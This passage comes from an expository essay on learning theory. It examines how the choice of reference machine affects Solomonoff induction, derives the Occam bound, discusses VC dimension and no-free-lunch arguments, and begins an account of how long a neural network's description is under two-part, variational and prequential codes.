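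Renaming corresponds to changing the format of a description, which people do all the time. A physicist who wants to describe the state of a gas as a string of bits can list the particles' positions before their velocities or after them, and the same state gets a different string in each format. Müller concludes that all attempts to remove the dependence on the machine must fail.

His theorems cover only the random walk, so they don't prove the general conclusion. The argument for it is still a good one against any method that considers only strings and what machines do with them. To prefer one naming over another, someone has to say what the strings stand for, and that information comes from outside the theory. For a neural network, it includes the format in which an engineer stores the parameters.

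### Small machines and reasonable languages

A more modest proposal is to accept only small machines. One candidate is John Tromp's binary lambda calculus, a programming language with almost no built-in operations, whose programs are strings of bits. A limit on size excludes the machine built around a million coin tosses, because that machine has to contain their results.

Requiring the reference machine to be small still allows some rigged machines. The machine that prints a thousand zeros and then ones forever on input 0 differs from U by a single short rule. The dogmatic prior that keeps an agent doing nothing is nearly as simple. "Small" also needs a definition. One can measure a machine's size by counting the states of a Turing machine, the symbols in a lambda expression or the gates in a circuit, but each measure is itself a description length for machines, with its own decoder.

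In machine learning, people usually rely on common sense instead. In *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model to predict the next item in a sequence leads it to favour simple explanations of the data. They call the worry about the choice of language "often overblown". They say one can use "reasonable" languages, which have no arbitrary built-in commands for specific objects, and that translating between these will add relatively little to the description length. They don't explain how to test whether a language is reasonable or estimate how much length translation adds.

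Many ordinary programming languages have a built-in command for a specific object, the constant π, and nobody considers them unreasonable. A language for machine learning may have convolution built in, an operation that applies the same small filter all over an image. This shortens the descriptions of image-recognition networks relative to those of, say, hand-written lists of rules. An engineer who works with images would call convolution a general tool, but the author of a competing list of rules might well disagree. In practice, the person comparing the models decides whether it counts as general, and may have a stake in the result.

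The proposal works better with two additions. The first is to publish the language before the models are trained, so that nobody can build a model into it. The second is to agree on a handful of allowed languages. If an interpreter between any two of them takes at most 10,000 bits, then a model whose shortest description is more than 20,000 bits shorter than another's in one language also has the shorter one in all the others. Those 20,000 bits are 2.5 kilobytes, which is tiny next to a network of several gigabytes. Common sense may therefore be enough for choosing the language when the gap between two models is large. However, the guarantee applies only to the shortest possible descriptions, and people can measure only upper bounds on their lengths.

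### Averaging over machines

If no single machine deserves to be the reference, one could divide one's confidence among all of them. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, does this with what he calls a hyperprior, which gives each universal machine $U_i$ a weight $H(U_i)$. The prediction is the weighted average

$$P(x) = \sum_i H(U_i)\,P_{U_i}(x)$$

where $P_{U_i}(x)$ is the probability that $U_i$ produces an output beginning with x when its input is a series of coin tosses. As data come in, machines that gave the data a high probability gain influence over the others. Young's main aim was to describe ideal learning from a collection of separate texts, which is how language models learn, whereas Solomonoff induction works on one long sequence. But his result also shows what averaging does to the choice of machine.

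Averaging over universal machines leaves the choice of prior as free as before. Young proves that the averages are exactly the priors that single universal machines already provide. If an average gives U a weight of 1/2, V a weight of 1/4, and so on, one machine can reproduce it by behaving like U after reading 0, like V after reading 10, and so on. On random input, this machine runs U half of the time and V a quarter of the time, so its prior is the average. Young also proves the converse, that every single-machine prior is an average of this kind. He acknowledges that his method depends on the hyperprior just as Solomonoff induction depends on the machine.

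The machines that the average was supposed to guard against can still dominate it. Suppose the made-to-order machine has a weight of only $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. The record of coin tosses has a probability of at least 1/2 on that machine, so it has at least $2^{-21}$ in the average, which corresponds to a description of at most 21 bits instead of a million. To prevent this, the machine's weight would have to be around $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. The obvious way to get such weights is to give machines with longer descriptions lower weights, but measuring the length of those descriptions again requires a reference machine.

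Marcus Hutter listed identifying natural machines as an open problem in 2009. Young considers his own theorem a partial answer, because it implies that any class of machines that is better for induction can't leave the weights arbitrary.

The hyperprior does let data correct the choice. If the texts come from a source with a weight of $2^{-20}$, encoding them with Young's average takes fewer than 20 extra bits compared with using the true source, however many texts there are. Over a million texts, that is less than 0.00002 bits per text. But a bad hyperprior could give the true source so little weight that the limit is a million extra bits instead of 20.

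### One agreed machine, with background knowledge kept apart

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, choose a machine U for convenience and give it a second input, q, which holds everything the user already knows or can look up, such as a snapshot of the web. The description length then counts only the bits the user needs in addition to q. They don't look for an absolute kind of simplicity, because the word "simplicity" can stand for any preference a person happens to have.

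Ebtekar and colleagues use *Hamlet* to illustrate this property, which they call accessibility. A description of the play can be its full text, a compressed copy, a command that downloads it, or the words "Text of Hamlet", if the reader knows where to find it. Someone who prefers a different computer can put an interpreter for it into q, and programs then only need to state where the interpreter is.

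Their main theorem compares Solomonoff induction that has access to q with any rival predictor. It measures performance by log loss, the number of bits it takes to encode the data x with a predictor's probabilities. If p is the rival's code, then

$$\text{loss}(\text{Solomonoff with } q) - \text{loss}(\text{rival}) \le I_q(p : x) + c$$

Here $I_q(p : x)$ is the number of bits that p saves in describing x for someone who already has q, and c is a constant that depends only on U. Suppose the data take 5,000 bits to describe with q alone, and 4,900 bits with q and p together. The rival can do better by at most 100 bits plus c. So a rival wins by a wide margin only if its code contains information about the data that q lacks. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create such information. Their results guarantee that no method within the user's reach would be much better,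 but not that the predictions will be accurate.

The constant c is a weak point in the guarantee because it depends on the choice of machine U. One can choose U so that all such constants are small, but with an unlucky choice c could exceed 5,000 bits, and the guarantee would be worthless for these data.

The arrangement of q matters as well. Ebtekar and colleagues mention the Library of Babel from Borges's story, which contains every possible book of 410 pages. It would be useless as background knowledge because directions to a particular book would be as complex as the book itself. A library would be useful if it gave a few books a special place, for example by putting *Hamlet* on an altar. So whoever arranges q can give a chosen object a short description, just as the designer of a machine can.

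Ebtekar and colleagues count pretrained language models among the things a user can obtain with a short command. Under their proposal, a published network of many gigabytes may have a description of 50 characters, while an unpublished network of the same size has a very long one. This makes sense if the question is which predictors a person has at hand. But the shorter description is no reason to trust the published network more, because publishing a network doesn't change what it does.

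### The machine as a statement of belief

Solomonoff came to regard the choice of machine as a way of stating what one already knows. Sterkenburg presents a theorem that supports this view, since it implies that choosing a machine amounts to choosing a prior. The theorem says that the priors that come from universal machines are the same as those someone could write down directly by using a computable rule to give every hypothesis in a certain very large class a positive weight.

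This is probably the most honest of the proposals, and it has practical uses. A chemist, for example, can put real knowledge into the prior by using a language that has names for the elements. But if people choose a machine on which their favourite model is short, the short description only reflects that they already found the model plausible, and it gives no reason to anyone who starts from a different machine.

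Even the link between a program's weight and its length is partly a matter of choice. A program of L bits gets the weight $2^{-L}$ because we assume that a fair coin produces the machine's input. With a biased coin, the weight would also depend on which bits the program contains, but by the same theorem, the resulting class of priors would not change. Sterkenburg concludes that the link between Solomonoff induction and Occam's razor is not very robust.

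A defender could reply that some languages have earned their place by working well in the past. Ebtekar and colleagues answer this with a counting argument. Suppose an unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers from 0 to 18, and someone has observed that it takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which predicts that f(0) is 0. The function

$$x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$$

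reduced to its remainder after division by 19, fits the same observations and predicts 9. In total, $19^{16}$ functions fit, and for each possible value of f(0) there are exactly $19^{15}$ of them. The observations by themselves favour no value over another.

The same counting argument applies if each observation is a whole solved problem instead of a single number. A series of past problems has equally many possible continuations that begin with each possible next problem. A language's good record is therefore a reason to choose it only for someone who already expects future problems to resemble past ones.

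### Letting the data decide

Given enough data from a source with computable probabilities, Solomonoff induction makes almost the same predictions on any universal machine. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a sequence that repeats one complicated image, which takes about a million bits to describe. Before any data arrive, the only guarantee is that it will make at most about a million errors. After the image has appeared once, the rest of the sequence can be described very briefly as "repeat that image", and the limit on future errors is close to zero. On a machine with the image built in, the limit would have been close to zero from the start, so a single copy of the image removes nearly all of that machine's advantage.

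The limit on future errors depends on how much one still needs to learn about the source after seeing the data so far. If the source later switches to a complicated pattern that the earlier data did not reveal, the limit stays almost as high as at the start.

All this holds for true Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run. Sterkenburg uses an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 to show that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can generate a sequence by running the predictor at each step and outputting the bit with the lower predicted probability, or either bit in a tie. The predictor then never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so its log loss after 1,000 bits is at least 1,000 bits. A predictor with the sequence's rule built in has a log loss of zero.

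A longer computation can approximate Solomonoff induction more closely, but it has to stop at some point to give a prediction. If a program determines when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can determine this, a computer cannot carry out the procedure.

In 2023, the philosopher Sven Neth posed a dilemma for Solomonoff induction. When critics object that the choice of machine is arbitrary, defenders reply that predictions from different machines converge. When critics object that the method is uncomputable, defenders reply that it can be approximated. But computable approximations don't always converge, so the two replies can't be used together.

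It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Putnam's sequence is built to defeat one particular predictor and may never occur outside a proof. Two good approximations that start from different machines could well agree on ordinary data. But the defender can no longer guarantee that they will, and the reply to the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary depended on that guarantee.

Predictors that consider fewer hypotheses can still have a convergence guarantee. The convergence theorem that Sterkenburg uses works for any list of hypotheses, as long as the true source is on the list. Suppose two people consider 99 possible coins, with probabilities of heads from 0.01 to 0.99, and each gives every coin some weight. If the real coin is among the 99, their predictions will almost certainly converge, whatever weights they started with. Much larger sets of hypotheses are still practical.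 Context tree weighting, which Rathmanner and Hutter describe as a very efficient approximation of Solomonoff induction, averages over all rules of a certain type that predict the next symbol from a limited number of preceding ones. But restricting the list is a more drastic choice than picking a machine, because a hypothesis that isn't on the list can never gain any weight.

It can also take many observations to offset the effect of the machine. If the machine gives one model a 400-bit advantage, and a second model encodes each observation in 0.01 fewer bits, offsetting that advantage takes 40,000 observations. If the two models differ only in conditions that nobody has tested, the observations never reduce the advantage.

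## Does a shorter description make a model more likely to predict well?

A model with a short description and few training errors will probably do well on new data of the same kind, provided nobody tailored the code used for descriptions to the training data. A theorem called the Occam bound quantifies this. But the theorem holds for any such code, including codes that give the shortest descriptions to models most people would call complicated. People who accept the theorem therefore still disagree about whether it supports Occam's razor.

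### Deriving the bound

For a model that answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a photograph shows a cat, the true error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong. Its training error is the share of the m training examples that it gets wrong. The theory assumes that all examples, old and new, are drawn independently from the same source. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls this the only assumption in the theory that nobody can verify.

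Start with a single model that someone picked before drawing the examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, limits how lucky this model can be:

$$P(\text{true error} - \text{training error} > \varepsilon) \le e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small probability of failure δ and solving for ε gives a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2m)}$. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is half a percentage point.

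But people usually pick a model because it did well on the examples, which makes this margin too small. Suppose coin tosses decide the labels of 20 photographs. A model that guesses at random has about a one in a million chance of getting all 20 right. Among $2^{20}$ such models, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 63%, but that model is no more likely than the others to label the next photograph correctly.

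The solution is to divide the probability of failure among the models. Take a prefix code for models, fixed in advance, and give a model of L bits the share $\delta\,2^{-L}$. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to each model with its own share in place of δ. The probability that at least one model exceeds its margin is at most the sum of the shares (the union bound), and by the Kraft inequality the shares add up to at most δ. Since $\ln(1/(\delta\,2^{-L})) = L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)$, the following holds for all models at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

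$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Shalev-Shwartz proves the bound this way in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, but with ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), which hardly changes the result for long descriptions. Because the bound covers all models at once, it holds no matter how someone searched for the model they chose.

### How much a short description is worth

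With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margins are as follows:

| Description length | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 7.6 |
| 10,000 bits | 24 |
| 43,000 bits | 50 |
| 173,000 bits | 100 |
| 100 million bits | 2,400 |

A model of 1,000 bits with a training error of 3% therefore has a true error of at most 10.6%, with 95% confidence. At 43,000 bits, or about 5 kilobytes, the margin alone is as large as the error of a coin toss. Beyond 173,000 bits the bound is true of any model whatever, since no error exceeds 100%. A network of 100 million bits would need about 3.5 billion examples to get the margin down to 10 points. (Researchers who compute such bounds for real networks compress the networks first.)

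The bound is somewhat loose. In Langford's example, a classifier makes 38 errors on 100 test examples. Hoeffding's inequality puts its true error between 26% and 50%, and an exact calculation narrows that to between 30% and 47%. The difference is larger for models with no training errors. A model with true error ε gets all m examples right with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$, so the same division of δ gives a margin of $(L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta))/m$. This margin is 1.2 percentage points for a 1,000-bit model and 11.6 for a 10,000-bit model. Langford also proves that nobody can improve on the Occam bound without extra information.

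A large margin in the bound is not evidence that a model predicts badly. A network that takes 100 million bits to describe and has a training error of 3% may well have a true error of 3.1%, but the bound is too loose to show whether it does.

If someone tests the finished network on 10,000 examples not used in training, Hoeffding's inequality for a single model applies, and the margin is 1.2 percentage points whatever the network's length. Langford recommends bounds of this type for reporting results. A test like this is usually better than a description length for judging how well an opaque model predicts on data of the same kind. Description length is useful when there are too few examples to set some aside, or when a learning algorithm needs a rule for choosing among models.

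### One model, two codes

Suppose two engineers each publish a code for describing models before anyone collects the data. One code has short codewords for the small filters common in image recognition, and the other is a general programming language. After training, the same model takes 1,000 bits in the image code and 10,000 bits in the general one. If its training error is 3%, the image code guarantees a true error of at most 10.6%, and the general code guarantees at most 27%. Both guarantees are valid, and the model's true error is the same under either code.

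Anyone unsure which code to use can combine several, as long as the list of codes is final before the data arrive. A leading 0 could mark the image code and a leading 1 the general code. The model would then take 1,001 bits, and the margin would still be 7.6 points. Combining 1,024 codes adds only 10 bits.

Suppose a third engineer waits until training is over, then writes a code that gives the finished model the one-bit codeword 1 and starts all other codewords with 0. The formula gives a margin of 0.55 points, but this figure is worthless. If coin tosses decided the labels of all 60,000 photographs, every model would have a true error of 50%. Yet a lookup table that stored those labels would have a training error of zero, and with the one-bit codeword the formula would limit its true error to 0.55%.

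The derivation fails at the step that divides up the probability of failure. If the coins had fallen differently, the engineer would have given the one-bit codeword to a different table. There are $2^{60{,}000}$ possible tables, but the Kraft inequality allows at most two one-bit codewords. In a code fixed in advance, nearly all the tables need about 60,000 bits or more. The margin for 60,000 bits is 59 points, enough to allow for a true error of 50%.

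The bound is therefore tighter when the model has a short description in a code chosen in advance, whatever the code. If an engineer had happened to give the model a one-bit codeword before seeing any data, the margin of 0.55 points would have applied even if the model consisted of a hundred million arbitrary numbers.

### Guarantees for very long programs

Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, numbers all possible classification programs in lexicographic order and considers only those whose number is $p^{p^p}$, where p is a prime no larger than the number of training examples. With 60,000 examples there are about 6,000 such programs. Thirteen bits are enough to identify one of them, so the bound's margin is 1.0 percentage point, yet the program for p = 11 is about a trillion bits long. In Shalizi's view, the proof works because there are few short strings, so anyone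 who finds a model with a short description has searched only a small set, and any other small set would work equally well.

Shalizi notes that the argument also works for programs selected at random, which answers the objection that these programs are simple because a short program can compute $p^{p^p}$ and print the program with that number. Someone could draw 6,000 programs of a million bits each at random and publish the list before seeing the data. On an ordinary reference machine, each program would almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, minus a few dozen at most. If the list is part of the decoder, each program takes 13 bits to specify and gets the same margin of 1.0 point.

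Probably none of the programs on the random list would fit the data, and a small margin is no use when it is added to a training error of 50%. The guarantee is useful only if the short codewords go to models that will turn out to fit, and the theorem doesn't help identify those models.

### Trading length against errors

The bound suggests a rule for choosing models, which is to minimize the training error plus the margin. This isn't the same as minimizing the length of a two-part code, as two hypothetical models trained on 60,000 examples show:

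| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the model | 1,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| Training error | 10% | 5% |
| Bits to correct the model's errors | 28,100 | 17,200 |
| Two-part code, total | 29,100 bits | 27,200 bits |
| Upper limit on true error | 17.6% | 29.0% |

The two-part code favours B, and the bound favours A. Grünwald and Langford showed in 2004 that, in the worst case, the two-part rule for classification doesn't approach the best available classifier even with unlimited data, a result that Zhu and Srebro (2025) recall in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*. This suggests that the rule penalizes length too little. The more favourable results for two-part codes assume that one of the hypotheses generated the data, whereas this worst case includes sources that none of the hypotheses describes correctly.

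That doesn't make A the better model. Its guarantee is better, but B's true error could easily be the lower of the two.

### Would complexity do just as well?

In 1987 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth published "Occam's Razor", which proves a theorem about short hypotheses in the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In PAC learning, an unknown rule called the target labels the examples, and an algorithm must find, with high probability, a hypothesis close to the target. The paper defines an Occam algorithm as one that quickly finds a hypothesis that agrees with all m examples and takes at most $\ell^c m^\alpha$ bits, where ℓ is the length of the target, c ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ α < 1.

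The hypothesis can be far longer than the target, but its length must grow more slowly than the number of examples. With ℓ = 100, c = 1 and α = 1/2, a million examples allow a hypothesis of 100,000 bits, and the margin for error-free models is 6.9 percentage points. A hundred million examples allow a million bits, and the margin falls to 0.7 points. The definition allows this extra length because finding the shortest hypothesis is computationally intractable for some classes of rules.

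The philosopher Daniel Herrmann objected to the way people interpret this theorem. His paper *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020) proves a very similar theorem that, interpreted the same way, would justify an "Anti-Occam's Razor", a preference for complex hypotheses. The original proof depends on how many hypotheses the algorithm considers, not on which ones. An algorithm that considers the 1,024 most complex hypotheses of a finite class gets the same margin as one that considers the 1,024 simplest.

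Either algorithm works only if its 1,024 hypotheses include a good one. Herrmann argues that this requires the hypotheses in a class to resemble one another in such a way that a restricted selection still contains one close to the target. He thinks this unstated assumption explains most of the success that people credit to simplicity.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* that an anti-Occam algorithm is not well defined in general. The same rule can have longer and longer descriptions, so there may be no most complex hypothesis to start from. Keeping only the shortest description of each rule would remove the problem, but finding those descriptions is intractable for some classes of rules.

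They also reject the claim that Occam algorithms need a similarity assumption. The limit $\ell^c m^\alpha$ is never below ℓ, so the target is always among the hypotheses the algorithm searches. Someone who doesn't know ℓ can start from the shortest hypotheses and raise the limit until one fits. Some other small set of hypotheses can be guaranteed to include the target only if the algorithm's designer already knows something about the target.

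In a later comment on the dispute, Shalizi sympathizes with much of the reply but thinks it is unfair on this point. Anti-Occam algorithms seem to him well defined but dependent on how one writes down the hypotheses, as the original Occam algorithms are.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis are right that starting from the bottom guarantees that the search will reach the target, but this advantage comes from having an ordered list with a beginning. A search from the top of a shuffled list of all the hypotheses will also reach the target eventually, as long as the order is fixed in advance. How many examples it needs depends on how far down the list the target is. Keinath-Esmail and Louis more or less grant this, since they write that other measures with a natural lower limit would also work in principle, and that description length is a convenient one.

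They agree with Herrmann's main conclusion. They regard Occam algorithms as practical tools for someone who knows little about the target, not as a reason to believe simple hypotheses. They quote Judea Pearl, whose 1978 work the 1987 theorem built on: "No logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility." They suspect the 1987 paper's remarks about Occam's razor were "decorative prose", the kind of speculation scientists add to make a technical result sound more important.

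### Simple classes instead of simple models

Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, thinks learning theory supports a version of Occam's razor that applies to classes of models rather than individual models. The paper measures the simplicity of a class by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of examples that models in the class can label in every possible way.

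For example, the rules that label all numbers above some threshold "yes" and the rest "no" can label a single number either way. Given two numbers, they cannot label the smaller "yes" and the larger "no", so their VC dimension is 1. The rules based on a sine wave of adjustable frequency also have only one parameter, but with the right frequency they can produce any labelling of arbitrarily many suitably placed points, so their VC dimension is infinite.

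If a class has a finite VC dimension, then with enough examples the training errors of all its models are probably close to their true errors, whatever the source of the data. The lower the dimension, the fewer examples this takes. If the dimension is infinite, there is no such guarantee. Sterkenburg's "core argument" is that anyone who wants a strong guarantee should therefore express their assumptions as a simple class. Simplicity here is a means to that guarantee, and the argument doesn't require the world to be simple.

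The guarantee only concerns how the chosen model compares with the best one in its class. In Sterkenburg's example, a camera photographs objects passing in a river, and a program has to recognize sea bass from the object's size and the picture's brightness. Suppose the program can only draw a straight line between bass and everything else, and no straight line has an error below 30%. The guarantee then leads to an error of about 30%, however many pictures there are. Someone who expects a curved boundary should choose a larger class and accept a weaker guarantee. In Sterkenburg's account, prior knowledge therefore limits the push towards simplicity.

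Sterkenburg's sequel, a draft from October 2025 with the same main title, extends the argument to regularization, which means accepting a somewhat worse fit in return for simplicity. If the river program's designer can't decide between straight lines, quadratic curves and cubic curves, the program can consider all three and add to the training error a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of the class.

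The derivation again divides up the probability of failure, this time among classes. In Shalev-Shwartz's version, the nth class on the list can get a share of $6/(\pi^2n^2)$, which is 61% for the first class, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. Sterkenburg argues that anyone who wants training errors to be informative across such a large collection must give up some fit for simplicity. He considers this a real justification, and it doesn't require liking simple models or believing that the truth is simple. It is still relative to the designer's list of classes. He also cautions that such guarantees are about probabilities before the sample is drawn, and that applying them to one finished model takes a further step of reasoning.

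VC dimension has an advantage over description length because it doesn't depend on the decoder, only on which labellings a class of models can produce. But it can't rank two finished models, because it is a property of a class and not of a single model. A class that contains only one network has a VC dimension of 0, even if the network takes 100 million bits to describe, and the same network also belongs to classes of infinite VC dimension.

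VC dimension is also far from the everyday meaning of "simple". Shalizi's 6,000 enormous programs have a VC dimension of at most 12, because matching every labelling of 13 examples would take 8,192 different models. Straight-line rules that use 1,000 features have a VC dimension of 1,001. By this measure, Shalizi's programs, each at least a trillion bits long, form a much simpler class than straight-line rules, which are one of the plainest methods in statistics. Sterkenburg's argument is sound, but it supports committing in advance to a small range of possibilities, which is close to what Shalizi and Herrmann already thought was responsible for good predictions.

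### What makes Solomonoff induction reliable

Solomonoff induction gives shorter programs more weight and has strong guarantees, so it is natural to credit the guarantees to the preference for short programs. Sterkenburg credits a property called dominance instead. If a mixture ξ gives the source $\mu_i$ the weight $w_i$, then for any data x

$$\xi(x) \ge w_i\,\mu_i(x)$$

because the other sources can only add to the total. Taking logarithms, the mixture needs at most $\log_2(1/w_i)$ bits more than $\mu_i$ to encode the data, as with Young's average over machines. All of this follows from the weight being positive. Suppose someone swaps the weights of a 10-bit program and a 1,000-bit program. The limit on the extra bits rises from 10 to 1,000 for the short program and falls from 1,000 to 10 for the long one, and the predictions still converge on either source.

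By the representation theorem, choosing a machine amounts to choosing a prior, so the same predictor can also be written as a list of weights. Dominance doesn't depend on how the predictor is written, so Sterkenburg doubts that Occam's razor helps explain why the method works.

A defender of simplicity can correctly reply that any weighting must give some preference to shorter programs, but this doesn't help with a choice between two particular models. The weights must add up to at most 1, and there are only finitely many programs below any given length, so beyond some length all the programs together have less than, say, 1% of the weight. But that length may be a trillion bits, and below it the weights can favour whichever programs their author likes.

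Solomonoff hoped that his method could at least serve as a "gold standard" for practical systems, an ideal that designers approach as computers improve. Sterkenburg finds this ideal too weak to guide them. It has the familiar problems with the choice of machine and with computable approximations, and it doesn't determine which approximations are better in the short term. He thinks it amounts to little more than advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible, and he questions whether that advice needed so much mathematics.

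### No free lunch, and whether real data are simple

The no-free-lunch theorems are the usual argument against any general preference for simplicity. They use the same counting as the example of functions on the numbers from 0 to 18. If we average over all rules that agree with the yes-or-no labels seen so far, every learner gets exactly half of the unseen labels right, whether it picks the simplest rule, picks the most complex one or guesses at random.

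This is compatible with the Occam bound, which guarantees good predictions without any assumption about the rule, because the bound is useful only to someone who has found a short model that fits. If all possible labellings are equally likely, the bound still holds, but such models practically never exist. For 60,000 labels decided by coin tosses, the probability that any model of up to 1,000 bits has a training error of 40% or less is below $10^{-220}$.

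Shalev-Shwartz asks how a learner that minimizes the training error plus the margin can eventually do about as well as any given Python program, when the no-free-lunch theorem implies that no fixed number of examples is enough to learn them all. Both are possible because the number of examples needed depends on the program. By his formula, coming within 5 points of an 8,000-bit program takes about 1.1 million examples, while a million-bit program takes about 139 million. A preference for short programs therefore helps early only if some short program does well.

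In a 2021 paper on the no-free-lunch theorems, Sterkenburg and Grünwald argued that every learning method relies on restrictive assumptions that make it succeed in some circumstances and fail in others. They held that learning theory can still justify a method, but only relative to the assumptions its user has put in. Micah Goldblum and three co-authors took a more optimistic position in 2024, arguing that real data favour a bias towards simplicity.

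The optimists can point out that treating all labellings as equally likely is also a drastic assumption, since it implies that learning is impossible, and real labels do not look random. Keinath-Esmail and Louis describe work by Mingard and colleagues on networks that learn Boolean functions, which turn several yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no answer. The networks learn simple functions well and do poorly on the vast majority, which are complex. Averaged over all functions, they do no better than chance, as the theorems require. Since such networks succeed on so many practical tasks, Keinath-Esmail and Louis infer that the data people care about must be simple in a similar sense. They think the main open question is why these data are simple.

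Mingard and colleagues measured simplicity with Lempel–Ziv, a standard file-compression method, as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg accepts that their finding is interesting but disagrees with people who treat the bias they found as an approximation of one universal simplicity. He argues that the bias matches a particular compressor and suits particular data, and that it would be useful to find out which data it suits.

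The evidence so far favors Sterkenburg, though the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Both sides can agree that a preference for simplicity is an assumption about the data and that it often works. The optimists would still need to show that the data are simple in a sense that doesn't change much from one reasonable decoder to another. A compressor's success on past data supports using it again on data from the same source, and the Occam bound can turn that support into a guarantee if people fix the code before they see the new examples. The guarantee doesn't cover data from a different source.

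## How long is the description of a neural network?

The description of a single neural network can be 32 million bits long or about 45,000, depending on how people count. A network consists of an architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts. People leave out of the count whatever part they assume the decoder already has, and the totals differ mainly because these assumptions differ.

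*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) describes the task as sending a message from Alice to Bob. Both have the same 50,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. Without a network she needs $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits per label, or about 166,000 bits in total. A network that recognizes the photographs could shorten the message, but Bob doesn't have the trained network, so Alice has to send it in some form.

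### Stored and compressed parameters

The simplest method is a two-part code in which Alice sends every parameter in the format computers normally use. At 32 bits each, a million parameters take 32 million bits, nearly 200 times as many as sending the labels without a network. Bob needs to know the architecture, the order of the parameters and the number format.

Many of these digits are unnecessary. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues count 16 bits per parameter, because rounding to that precision hardly affects performance. Ordinary file compression saves little more. On a network of 38 million parameters, gzip reduced the 16-bit values to 92.2% of their size, and LZMA2, a stronger program, reduced them to 89.1%.

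Methods designed for networks do better. Pruning sets unimportant parameters to zero, and quantization rounds the rest to a few permitted values. Suppose Alice can set 900,000 of the million parameters to zero and round each of the others to one of 16 values. The remaining 100,000 parameters take 4 bits each, or 400,000 bits in total. She also has to tell Bob which parameters are not zero, which takes about 469,000 bits. With the list of 16 values, the network takes about 870,000 bits, still five times as many as the labels alone. Blier and Ollivier collected published results for CIFAR-10 that show the same pattern. Compression shrank networks with an accuracy of about 93% from more than 428 million bits to more than 14 million.

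In another method, Bob uses a short seed to generate a random starting point and k random directions in the space of all parameters. Alice trains only k numbers, which set how far to move in each direction. On CIFAR-10, 2,900 numbers were enough for 70% accuracy, so at 32 bits each this network takes 92,800 bits, plus the bits needed to encode the labels once Bob has it. The random directions contain 2,900 times as many numbers as the network has parameters, but Alice doesn't need to send them because Bob generates them from the seed.

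### The variational code

A network often works about as well with a parameter of 0.32 as with 0.31. The variational code uses this by replacing each exact value with a probability distribution, which is wide where precision matters little. Before training, Alice and Bob agree on a prior α over the parameters. Alice then trains a distribution β to minimize

$$\mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\big[-\log_2 P_\theta(\text{labels} \mid \text{images})\big]$$

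The first term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\log_2(\beta(\theta)/\alpha(\theta))$ over θ drawn from β. It is the length in bits of the network's description. The second term is the average length of the labels' description.

The "bits-back" argument explains how a real message can be this short. Suppose Alice also wants to send Bob an encrypted file, whose bits look random. She uses some of these bits in place of coin tosses to draw one set of parameters θ from β. She sends θ in the prior's code, to some fine precision, and then the labels. Bob now has everything Alice trained on, so he can repeat her training, obtain β and work out which bits of the file led her to this θ. He has received that part of the file without any extra bits being sent, so Alice subtracts its length from the length of the network's description. The bits used for the fine digits of θ cancel,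 and the KL divergence remains.

Blier and Ollivier used a prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A parameter whose distribution stays equal to the prior adds no bits to the description. If training moves the centre to 0.05 and narrows the standard deviation to 0.005, the parameter takes 3.3 bits. If 15,000 of a network's million parameters need this much precision and the rest stay at the prior, the description takes about 50,000 bits. This total leaves out the prior and Alice's training procedure, which Bob already has. He receives a random draw from β, so this code doesn't describe a particular network that Alice had already trained.

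### The prequential code

The prequential code never sends any parameters. It works as follows:

1. Alice sends the first few labels without a network, at 3.32 bits each.
2. Alice and Bob separately train the same network on these labels. Because they follow identical steps, they get identical parameters.
3. Alice encodes the next block of labels with the network's probabilities, so the labels it considers likely take few bits.
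4. Both retrain on all the labels Bob now has, and they repeat the last two steps until the labels run out.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists what the two must share beforehand: the architecture, the initialization (the parameters' starting values), the optimizer (the rule that adjusts them), its hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each adjustment) and the inputs, here the photographs. If training involves random choices, they also need the same random seed. Their computers' results must match to the last digit, or Bob could end up with a different network and decode the wrong labels.

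With invented but plausible costs per label, a network of a million parameters might give these totals:

| Labels | Network that encodes them | Bits per label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none | 3.32 | 332 |
| 101–1,000 | trained on the first 100 | 2.8 | 2,520 |
| 1,001–5,000 | trained on the first 1,000 | 2.0 | 8,000 |
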